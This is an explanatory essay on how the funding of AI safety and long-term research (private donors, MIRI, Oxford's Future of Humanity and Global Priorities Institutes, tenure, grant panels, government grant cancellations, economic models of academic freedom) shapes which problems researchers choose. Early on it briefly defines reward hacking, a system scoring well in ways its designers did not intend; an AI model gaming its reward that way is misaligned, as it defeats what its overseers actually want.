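# Funding AI safety and long-term research outside academia, and what each source of money does to the choice of research problems

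## What does it mean to choose your own research problems?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of it is technical, such as alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another part is governance, the study of the laws, treaties and company rules that cover how people build and use these systems. Long-term research, such as work on how humanity might go extinct and how to prevent it, has a subject or payoff many years ahead. The two overlap a good deal because many people who study the long-run future have come to think that AI will determine much of it.

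People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would bring in work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They observe that researchers and organisations often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The boundaries of a discipline affect how people evaluate research and whom the public treats as an expert, and these effects grow once journals, departments and funding bodies adopt those boundaries. A researcher with an unusual problem therefore has a practical interest in whether a funder counts it as AI safety.

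Some of this work fitted badly into university departments. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford research group where he worked, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. His institute started with none of these. Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, but the trouble with disciplines is easy to explain, because departments hire and promote within their own subject. The institute sat inside the Faculty of Philosophy and found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from other disciplines, although a question like "how likely is humanity to survive this century?" needs biologists and computer scientists at least as much as philosophers.

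Some AI safety problems do fit within academic departments. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that paper with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. A computer science department can judge work on reward hacking by its existing standards, but it has none for work on the next thousand years, and researchers who choose such problems depend most on who funds them.

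### Early money

Private donors paid for some of the earliest work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. A small nonprofit could change direction like this with the consent of its founders and, eventually, its donors.

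Donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were small at first. They began in April 2001, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki. The technology investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important backer until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in 2010–11. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published his reasons for not recommending the institute. He later ran Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry in the wiki of a discussion site for effective altruists.

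Universities became involved from 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of the gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, a group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that began as a three-year project. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its researchers did not have to teach. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. In January 2018 Oxford opened a second institute, the Global Priorities Institute, which favoured projects unlikely to come out of "the normal run of academic research". The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* reports that it started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors.

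So the institutes were based at universities, but much of their money was private. By Sandberg's count, about 60% of the Future of Humanity Institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and its Global Priorities Institute shut at the end of July 2025.

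Organised grantmaking dates from the mid-2010s. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held its first grant round in 2015, and $1.8 million of it went to researchers at Bostrom's institute. The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, as its outgoing manager recalls in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. It funded individuals as well as organisations, so an independent researcher, meaning someone whose research is not directed by an employer, could now apply for a grant without having to know a rich donor.

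### Who pays, who employs, who judges

Research involves a funder, an employer and someone who judges the results. In a typical company, management fills all three roles. In a university, different groups usually fill them. A public agency may fund a project, while the university employs the researchers and journal referees judge the results.

The Future of Humanity Institute and the philosophy faculty disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Even with a donor's consent, researchers could not always pursue the work they chose. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, had led a COVID-19 forecasting project and wanted to expand it. Philanthropists offered the money, but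 the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

Agenda freedom is a researcher's power to choose, change and drop research problems without someone else's consent. Other people can limit it at four points:

- **Selection:** before the work starts, someone decides whether the problem, or the person, gets money or a post.
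- **Direction:** while the work is going on, someone can add to it, alter it or stop it.
- **Judgement:** afterwards, someone decides whether the work was good, and a researcher who can guess the verdict will often adjust in advance.
- **Renewal:** someone decides whether there will be another year.

A researcher can have a lot of freedom in their daily work but little job security. Bostrom's staff had wide latitude over what they did all day, but their first contracts ran for two or three years, and Sandberg thinks "maybe about 30%" of them received an extension.

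### One problem under four arrangements

Ruth Calder, a hypothetical 34-year-old mathematician, wants to know whether a treaty limiting dangerous AI could stay in force for two hundred years, through wars, regime changes and the disappearance of some of its signatories. To find out, she has to read the histories of very old institutions, build game-theoretic models and learn enough about computer chips to know what an inspector could check. She expects to have nothing worth publishing for three years, and the answer may be no, which would be a dull result.

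Ruth could look for a job at an AI company, which is the main alternative for people in AI safety. Some alumni of the Oxford institute did this, including Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Company jobs raise separate questions, mainly about commercial interest, and are outside this comparison. Her other options are a tenured post, a one-year grant, a job at a nonprofit and her own savings.

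In *Tenure*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) defines tenure as an indefinite appointment that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances such as a financial emergency. Tenure is a precommitment, meaning a binding promise that the payer will not later interfere with the choice of problems. The AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which many American universities have written into their faculty handbooks, entitles academics to full freedom in research as long as they perform their other duties adequately. With tenure, then, Ruth has little to fear at renewal. Teaching and committees take up her time, but nobody can order her to stop working on the treaty.

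The tenured route limits Ruth's choice of problems mainly through selection. The 1940 statement allows a probationary period of up to seven years. Ruth formally has the same academic freedom during probation as everyone else, but the colleagues who vote at the end of it will look at what she has published. Spending three years without publishing, on a question that no mathematics department recognises, would be risky. She will probably prove respectable theorems until she is forty and start on the treaty then, if she still wants to. Even after that she is subject to some judgement, because tenure secures only her own salary and she must still persuade a grant panel if she wants assistants. Most academics do not have tenure; the AAUP puts the tenured share of the American academic workforce at about 21%.

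A one-year grant needs only one funder's approval, given at the start. Suppose a foundation gives Ruth $80,000. How free she is after that depends on the wording of the award. She may spend a restricted grant only on a stated project, but she can use an unrestricted grant for anything she does. Propel Nonprofits explains in *Managing Restricted Funds* that the restriction is written in the "gift instrument", often an award letter, and can tie the money to a purpose or a period. If Ruth's letter names the durability of AI treaties and in month five she decides that the real problem is chip inspection, she has to ask the foundation before switching. Under what the Mott Foundation's *Types of Support* calls a general purpose grant, the recipient decides how to use the money, so she could switch without asking.

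Having to renew her funding limits her more. She needs three years and has funding for one, so by about month nine she must apply again with nothing finished. The obvious remedy is to complete a smaller piece of work by then that will impress a reader, whether or not it is needed to answer the treaty question.

Many foundations prefer to give to charities, so Ruth, as an individual, may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status. One such sponsor, Convergence Analysis, says in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* that it holds the money, pays the team and handles the tax filings, while the researcher does the research, finds the funding and recruits. It charges about 7% of what the project spends and wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, so Ruth's grant would be too small. According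 to the accountants' body AICPA & CIMA, a sponsor must keep discretion and control over the funds for gifts to be tax-deductible in the United States. This gives one more party the power to refuse a project.

A charity that hosts a grantmaker can also influence which applications are funded, without applicants seeing it. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager writes in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that unusual grants, including some to individuals, took up disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that hosted the fund. Over the years, the manager began to take that charity's limits into account when considering applications.

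**An independent research organisation** is a research body, usually a nonprofit, that belongs to no university, government or AI company. It selects problems when it hires, so the director has to want the treaty question studied, or want Ruth enough to accept it. Management then directs the research and may change its mind. MIRI spent 2013 to 2018 on foundational mathematics, tried engineering-heavy research as well from 2017, and grew pessimistic about its existing research in 2020. By 2024 it was putting much of its effort into public communication and starting a programme on technical AI governance. If Ruth had joined in 2014 as a pure mathematician, MIRI would have moved away from her subject within ten years, though by 2024 her treaty question might have suited it.

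Her colleagues and the organisation's donors judge the work, and renewal depends on the organisation's runway, which is how long it can keep working on the money it has. Runway is cash divided by monthly spending, but restrictions on the cash complicate the calculation. If a nonprofit has $900,000 in the bank and spends $50,000 a month, but $600,000 is restricted to a project it has not begun, it can fund its present work for six months rather than eighteen. These restrictions can be hard to see in the accounts. In an example from Propel Nonprofits, an organisation wins $60,000 for a three-year programme and must record all of it as income in the first year, although it can use only $20,000 that year.

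**Savings.** If Ruth has $150,000 and lives on $3,750 a month, her money will last forty months, just enough for the three years she thinks she needs. Nobody else chooses her problem or directs her work, and she can drop the treaty for another problem whenever she likes. Nobody has to read her work either, so judgement comes late. If she wants a grant or a post in month forty, a committee of strangers will assess all three years of work at once, and she may have had little practice explaining why the question mattered.

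## How do universities and public grants shape what academics study?

A university would let Ruth Calder work on treaties that last two hundred years. But she is still under pressure from the people who decide on her job, grants and timetable, because she can usually guess what they would prefer.

### Publication records and tenure

Most members of a tenure committee cannot follow every candidate's work in detail, so the committee relies on things it can count. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on how AI research and peer review adapt to each other, cites two older results on the effects of such measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. In 2016, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled a science in which survival depends on publication, and found that weaker methods can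 spread even when nobody cheats. The obvious consequence is that candidates prefer problems that will produce papers before the tenure vote.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on tenure. The study followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines, most of whom won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after. Publication rates rose steeply during probation and typically peaked the year before tenure. The rise ended at the same point relative to tenure whether people got it six years after their doctorate or fourteen, so age does not explain the change.

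Tripodi and colleagues also checked whether topics changed, by grouping each person's papers according to the references they shared. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, and about a third dropped one. Their work also became more novel compared with earlier science as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect if probation keeps people on safe problems. But almost everyone also continued with at least one old topic, and very few changed direction completely.

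After tenure, a smaller share of researchers' papers ranked among the top 5% most cited in their field and year. Researchers may have taken bigger risks and mostly failed, they may have relaxed, or citations may be slow to reach unfamiliar work. The data cannot separate these explanations. The sample also includes only people who got tenure, so it leaves out those who spent the years before tenure on a strange problem and lost their jobs.

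Academics face pressure over their choice of topics even before probation, while they are still students. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) covers more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics over six decades. Students who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics went on to have more impact than those who stayed very close or moved very far away. Many of the most successful began in a secondary area of the mentor's expertise. These are correlations, and able students may choose better topics. Still, a doctoral student who took them as career advice would choose one of the supervisor's secondary topics over one far from the supervisor's work.

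### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Most applications for research grants fail. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) reports that success rates in 2020 ranged from 11% at the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, to 33% at the German Research Foundation. The rate was 21% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life science. At rates like these, small differences in reviewers' scores decide which projects are funded.

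*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes how the NIH scores grant applications. A panel of about twenty scientists considers each application. Two to five of them read it closely and write critiques, and after a discussion every member gives it a mark from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The agency averages the marks, multiplies by ten and funds applications from the best score down until the money runs out, with exceptions about 5% of the time.

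Averaging reviewers' scores hides disagreement. If 1 is the best score, and ten reviewers all give proposal A a 3 while five give proposal B a 1 and five give it a 6, A ranks higher, with an average of 3.0 against 3.5. Yet half the panel thinks B is exceptional, and nobody thinks that of A.

Carson and his co-authors tested whether scientists would choose the same way. They showed biomedical researchers with a record of NIH funding real, anonymised project abstracts, each with thirty invented reviewer scores, and asked them to rank four projects at a time. On average, the researchers would accept a mean score 0.1 points worse in return for one extra unit of variance, the usual statistical measure of spread. At that rate, the variance of B's marks, 6.25, makes up for about 0.6 points, more than the half point by which B trails, so the researchers would have funded B.

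Ranking by these preferences would move 58% of projects up or down the list, but only about 5% would gain or lose funding using the whole sample's preferences, and about 10% using those of the scientists closest to each project's subject. The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment cannot show that divisive projects turn out better. The NIH has not given researchers access to individual reviewers' scores, so nobody outside the agency can check this against its past grants. It is not known whether a panel of philosophers or computer scientists would share these preferences.

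The finding about close experts is surprising because earlier work pointed the other way. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) assigned evaluators to research proposals at random, so the results can't be explained by harsh reviewers choosing certain subjects. According to Carson and colleagues' summary, scientists judged proposals inside their own area more harshly than proposals outside it. Both findings can be true, because scoring a proposal, which is all that NIH panels ask reviewers to do, is a different task from deciding what to do with other people's scores. An expert may see every weakness in a bold plan and mark it down, yet back a similar plan after seeing that several colleagues scored it very highly.

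Other studies look at the applicant's record. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues (2022) found that applicants to the European Research Council who had published risky work were less likely to win a grant, whether they were highly cited or beginners. Researchers with a record of novel work also got lower ratings in a Swiss programme. Early-career scientists who won European grants were more likely to take risks afterwards than those who were turned down, but there was no such effect among senior scientists.

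The same review also cites some evidence in favor of competitive funding. One study found that competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but this held only for high-status scientists. For low-status scientists, competitive funding was associated with less novelty. Someone like Ruth, with an odd question and no reputation outside mathematics, would probably fare worst.

### Time spent asking for money

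In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu helped to run Fast Grants, a programme that gave scientists quick money for work on COVID-19. *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reports their later survey of the recipients. 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

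The survey's 81 respondents had all applied to an alternative to the usual funders and received money from it, so these figures don't describe scientists in general, though people often quote them as if they did. The people asking the questions had given respondents that money and were known to dislike the existing system. The 78% also refers to a hypothetical situation, and people who say they would change a lot may not do so. Experiments with freer funding test this more directly.

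The quarter of working time reported by Fast Grants recipients seems unusually high. Myers analyzed survey responses from 2,640 professors at about 150 major American universities, all of whom did at least some research, fundraising and other work. They expected to spend about 7 hours a week on fundraising, or 15% of their working time. A quarter of their average week would be more than 12 hours, which is over one standard deviation above the mean. So the Fast Grants recipients either spent unusually long on fundraising or remembered spending more time on it than they did.

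Myers then asked whether fundraising reduces the time professors spend on research. Allowing for the amount of grant money they expected, professors who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan to spend significantly less on research. But 10% more time on teaching, administration and other duties went with nearly 3% less on research. He got similar results when he used differences between fields in how hard it is to win money, which reduces the risk that the results reflect people with good ideas doing more of everything. The data are also weak because only about 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, and the hours are their own forecasts for the next five years.

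Why might applications cost so little research time? Partly because writing one involves thinking about the research. Myers cites a survey in which scientists said that about 38% of the time they spent preparing federal proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. He uses a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose *n* identical scientists compete for one grant worth *v*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. In equilibrium their combined effort costs

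*v*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Ten applicants competing for a $100,000 grant spend $90,000 worth of effort between them. If that effort produces nothing, a lottery is better because it awards the same grant without the wasted work. The contest is better if each hour of effort is worth more to society than it costs the applicant.

All of this evidence is about how much time academics spend on research, and Myers's result is a good reason to be sceptical of the claim that applications crowd research out. It doesn't change the 78% figure, because a professor can do twenty hours of research a week and spend all twenty on the version of the problem that a panel would accept. Even if a third of proposal-writing is real research, it addresses a question the applicant thought somebody would fund.

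### Departments, teaching and committees

The evidence on disciplinary boundaries is weaker and mostly testimony. Besides the trouble with hiring senior people from other subjects, Sandberg complains that Oxford made it impossible to appoint anyone without a conventional academic background, typically a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He thinks this hurt minorities in particular. Such a rule also indirectly narrows the range of topics, since people with unusual careers often bring unusual questions. However, it protects a department from hiring someone whose work nobody there can assess.

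Teaching and administration take up academics' time but don't determine what they study. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023), the survey behind Myers's figures on fundraising, found that administrative work often jumps when professors get tenure. Over the first ten years after tenure, extra administration, teaching and other duties account for about 80% of the decline in time spent on research and fundraising. The survey compared professors at different career stages instead of following the same people over time, so some of the pattern may come from who stays in the job.

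Tripodi and colleagues found that output falls after tenure in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but holds up in laboratory subjects, where professors share the work with students and junior researchers. A mathematician who publishes less at forty-five may be working less, attempting harder problems, or spending time on administration such as running the admissions committee. Tenure would free Ruth to work on the treaty, but at about the same time her department would start asking her to do more administrative work. It is unclear whether having less time for research also pushes people towards smaller problems, but a question that requires learning three new literatures seems likely to suffer more than the next theorem in a familiar series.

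### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom's Oxford institute faced most of these pressures. Its first big project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff tried to produce what the EU had paid for while protecting some time for the questions they cared about. There were only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which affected whom it could hire. Sandberg quotes a complaint from this period that, without enough unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots".

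Private money could also steer the work. The reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether it was dangerous for insurers to rely on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thinks the project was useful but "not a natural fit".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, became a bestseller, and money stopped being the main problem. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017. The next year it and Good Ventures, another philanthropic organisation, promised up to £13.3 million, with £6 million firmly committed at the start. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Researchers could then set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy, and the staff grew to around 40.

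The faculty was still the employer, though, and every post and payment went through it. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting the money into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails. The institute's administrators jokingly made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford". In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

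Accounts of why the Future of Humanity Institute closed differ, and most of the detail comes from the institute's side. Its closing statement blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on closure after doing so, but it did not give a reason. A spokesperson quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers, also without giving a reason.

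Former staff partly blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics.

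In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, which concluded in August that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that the email was not a reason for the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

There is little evidence here that Oxford objected to the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied overlapping questions in the same faculty, stayed open fifteen months longer than Bostrom's institute, and Oxford said in its statement that it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The case more likely shows that an employer can end a research programme for reasons unrelated to its ideas, and that a donor's millions do not help if the employer will not process them.

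The Global Priorities Institute had fitted in better at Oxford. Ough calls it "more academically legible", and it did publish papers on the long-term future and AI risk in philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. People from its economics training programme went on to Stanford, MIT and Chicago. The institute still closed after seven years. It gives no reason on its closing page, so the closure is poor evidence for any theory about Oxford.

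### When governments withdraw grants

Public agencies can also cancel a grant after awarding it. In 2025 the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research in most fields outside medicine, terminated large numbers of grants. Two more health agencies did the same in early 2026, according to Ross (2026) in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*. Ross campaigns for the affected researchers, so he is not a neutral observer, but he also works on a database of terminated grants that lists individual awards, which others can check.

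Officials terminated some of the grants because of their topics. Ross writes that one NSF grant cancelled in May 2026 appears to concern one of the diversity subjects that the administration has been trying to suppress. A researcher who had passed peer review and begun work on such a subject could lose the money because officials disliked the subject. Cancelling grants for this reason is a blunter way to direct research than any of the four limits on agenda freedom.

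Other cases had little to do with the research topic. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, saying that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. The grants covered a wide range of subjects, and Ross believes the real target was the university, whose academics had fought earlier terminations in court. The NSF had already terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025, and a court had ordered it to restore them.

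The general shortage of money has affected far more scientists. *Survey* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post from the company Granted AI, reports on a poll of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers that the health news site STAT published in March 2026. More than a quarter had laid off laboratory staff, and over 40% had cancelled planned projects. Granted AI also reports that 81% of junior scientists on the tenure track said the disruption could endanger their tenure. These figures are second-hand, and researchers in trouble may have been more likely to answer.

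A funding shortage can change what academics study even when no official names a topic. In a second experiment by Carson and colleagues, scientists chose a portfolio of projects and then learned that their budget had shrunk. They cut the projects reviewers disagreed about. When the budget grew instead, they added few such projects. If real panels behave the same way, a few lean years could make public funding more cautious for some time after the money returns.

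### What universities protect

A tenured professor who gives up a fashionable problem for an obscure one still gets paid. Myers and colleagues found that full professors earned about $200,000 a year on average and assistant professors about $126,000. Institution, rank, duties and sources of income explained much of the variation between people, and adding publications, citations and grants explained only about 3% more. Salaries differ somewhat by field, with economists and lawyers earning more than historians, but within a field they hardly depend on the problem. The main exception is professors in "soft-money" posts, who raise part of their own salary from grants and therefore have to care what funders like.

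Universities also keep subjects going for a very long time. Bostrom complained to Ough that when someone who teaches ancient philosophy retires after forty years, the faculty looks for another person to teach ancient philosophy. This was frustrating for an institute that wanted to move quickly into new questions, but it secures a place for scholars of Aristotle without relying on a donor's continued interest.

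Oxford's slowness also had benefits. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom wrote that the university's "magisterial inefficiency" had hiding places "for fragile weeds to bloom". His institute, which began with three years of funding, lasted nineteen years. Near the end, its senior staff discussed leaving the university but hesitated because they valued the connection with Oxford.

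## What does freedom over the agenda cost, and does it improve research?

A payer who lets Ruth Calder choose her own problem risks her spending a year on something the payer did not want. Directing her avoids that risk, but she will probably ask for more money. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents an economic model of this trade-off. The model assumes that a company can buy exclusive rights to any idea, which rules out the usual argument for public research money, that companies underinvest in basic research because competitors can use the results for free. Aghion and his co-authors still found a reason to leave early research to universities.

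### When freedom beats direction

In the model, research is a chain of *k* stages that starts from an initial idea. It yields a product worth *V* if every stage succeeds, and nothing if any stage fails. At each stage a scientist can follow the strategy the payer wants, called "practical", which moves the idea to the next stage with probability *p*, or an "alternative" strategy, which has no chance of doing so.

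Scientists learn which strategy they prefer only once they have studied the idea. With probability α they prefer the practical one. A scientist who has to follow the other strategy suffers a loss of enjoyment worth *z* dollars. Everyone could also earn *R* in another occupation, such as driving a taxi. A free scientist will therefore work for *w*ₐ = *R*, while a directed scientist, who has a 1 − α chance of being stuck with unwanted work, asks for

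*w*ₚ = *R* + (1 − α)*z*.

At the last stage, one free scientist brings the payer an expected α*pV* − *R*, and one directed scientist brings *pV* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*. Direction is better when (1 − α)*pV* is greater than (1 − α)*z*, which simplifies to

*pV* > *z*.

The 1 − α cancels because a scientist's desire to work on something else causes both the lost output under freedom and the extra pay under direction.

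At an earlier stage *i*, success only gives the payer the chance to try the next stage, and the expected value of that chance is Πᵢ₊₁. Direction is better when *p*Πᵢ₊₁ > *z*. Πᵢ₊₁ is smaller at earlier stages, so the case for freedom is strongest early on. Aghion and colleagues prove that once direction becomes better, it stays better until the end, even if some stages are much harder than others.

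Suppose a line of research has four stages, each of which takes one scientist a year and succeeds 20% of the time, and the final product is worth $200 million. A scientist who is free to choose what to work on costs $100,000 and would choose the funder's line 80% of the time. A scientist who must follow the funder's direction costs $200,000. The extra $100,000 compensates for the 20% chance of being assigned work the scientist would not have chosen, so *z*, the extra pay required for doing such work, is $100,000 / 0.2 = $500,000.

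| Stage | Value of success | Expected payoff, free scientist | Expected payoff, directed scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | $200 million | $31.9 million | $39.8 million |
| 3 | $39.8 million | $6.27 million | $7.76 million |
| 2 | $7.76 million | $1.14 million | $1.35 million |
| 1 (first) | $1.35 million | $116,000 | $70,000 |

At the last stage, giving the scientist freedom saves $100,000 in pay but loses $8 million in expected value, because one time in five the scientist works on something else. At the first stage, it saves the same amount but loses only about $54,000 in expected value.

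The range in which freedom is the better choice can be narrow. Free research is worth funding only if α*p*Π is greater than *R*, so *p*Π has to lie between *R*/α and *z*. In the example, that range is $125,000 to $500,000. An extra stage at the beginning of the line would be worth too little to fund under either arrangement.

Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that takes ten stages to develop and is then worth $10 billion. They put the chance of completing the last nine stages at one in a thousand, so success at the first stage is worth about $10 million. They suggest that freedom "may well" be better at that stage if free scientists cost $100,000 a year and directed ones $200,000. For one scientist working for one year, this is true only if *p*(1 − α) is below 1%. If all the stages are equally hard, the chance of success at each stage, *p*, is about 46%, and a free scientist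 would have to choose the payer's line of research about 98% of the time. With a team of twenty, the saving in pay rises to $2 million, and 57% is enough. The case for freedom therefore depends a great deal on how large salaries are compared with the value of success.

Two extensions of the model make freedom more attractive. In one, the payer can hire several scientists per stage, each with a separate chance of success. In Aghion and colleagues' eight-stage example, scientists who choose their own work cost nothing. If they do the first three stages, the line of research has a 7.8% chance of completing all eight. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because directed scientists are expensive and the company hires only about two of them for the second stage.

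In the other extension, a scientist who departs from the payer's line of research has a probability *p*ᵣ of producing a revolutionary idea that opens γ new lines, each worth Π*. Direction is then better only if *p*Πᵢ₊₁ > *z* + *p*ᵣγΠ*. In the four-stage example, a 10% chance of opening one new line worth $11 million would be enough to make freedom the better choice at the second stage too. Companies in the model ignore these new lines because they are too far from a payoff to be worth pursuing at company salaries.

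An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2005) contains another argument for freedom, which applies when the director knows less than the scientists. If nobody can tell at the start which of two approaches is better, a director will put everyone on the one that looks more promising. Free scientists will sometimes try the other, and whoever directs the later stages can use what they learn. This seems closer to Ruth's situation than the drug example is, since no donor knows whether treaties or chip inspection is the better problem.

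### Why the promise has to be binding

In Aghion and colleagues' model, a company has to pay scientists the higher salary from the start because it cannot bind itself to leave them free. If it promised freedom and offered the lower salary, scientists would expect it to overrule them later. A company could also restrict their research without forbidding anything. Aghion and colleagues give the example of an owner who buys laboratory equipment that works for only one kind of experiment, which leaves the scientists unable to do any other kind.

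Aghion and colleagues call academia a precommitment because universities have given up the power to break their promise of research freedom, which makes the promise believable. They suspect that universities can do this mainly because they are nonprofit. A dean's pay doesn't rise when a laboratory switches to a more profitable project, so a dean has little reason to monitor the scientists, whereas a chief executive whose pay depends on the share price has a strong reason to do so. In the 2005 version, they add that tenure reinforces the commitment.

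Some companies do allow scientists some freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They explain this by supposing that managers must put effort into understanding a project before they can overrule its scientists. Managers put in more effort as the payoff gets closer, so scientists lose their freedom gradually. The problem of trust remains, because managers decide how closely to examine a project only after agreeing the salary.

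### What follows for a donor who can decline to renew

The model includes only universities and companies, and its scientists cannot be self-employed. The following inference about philanthropists is based on the model, but Aghion and colleagues do not make it.

Suppose a philanthropist gives Ruth an unrestricted grant for one year and can decline to renew it. Let *L* be what losing the renewal would cost her, and *q* be how much she thinks switching problems would raise her chance of losing it. She will switch only if switching is worth more than *qL* to her. Suppose moving from treaties to chip inspection is worth $30,000 to her and *L* is $60,000. If *q* is 0.4, her expected loss is $24,000 and she moves. If *q* is 0.6, her expected loss is $36,000 and she stays with treaties, although nobody has told her to. Hearing of one funder abandoning a subject is enough to put *q* well above zero.

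If Ruth expects this pressure, she will value the donor's promise less and want more pay before she accepts it. The donor then pays part of the extra salary she would want for directed work, but still cannot direct her.

A nonprofit donor may also find it harder than a dean to promise freedom. The dean has little stake in the results and so can leave scientists alone. Someone who gives away a fortune to prevent an AI catastrophe cares a great deal about the results, and so has strong reason to watch Ruth's work closely. Such a donor could commit more firmly by paying for several years up front, or by announcing that renewal will not depend on the topic. A donor who supports many researchers also has a reputation to protect, which may strengthen the commitment.

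Some pressure at renewal can still be useful. Aghion and colleagues show that weak incentives, such as prizes and citations, can improve early research if they bring back scientists who only slightly prefer to go elsewhere, but not those who strongly prefer it. A donor's power over renewal could work the same way if *qL* is small, but for an independent researcher *L* may be an entire income.

### How much pay scientists give up

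The model requires scientists to value freedom enough to accept lower pay for it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) tried to measure this trade-off. Comparing salaries in free and directed jobs makes it hard to see, because able people tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Suppose a strong candidate has two offers, $100,000 from a laboratory that lets its staff publish and $120,000 from one that doesn't. Choosing the freer job would cost this candidate $20,000. A weaker candidate has offers of $70,000 and $80,000, neither of which allows publishing. Across all four offers, the one that allows publishing pays $100,000 and the other three average $90,000, so freedom would appear to raise pay if the offers were compared without regard to who received them.

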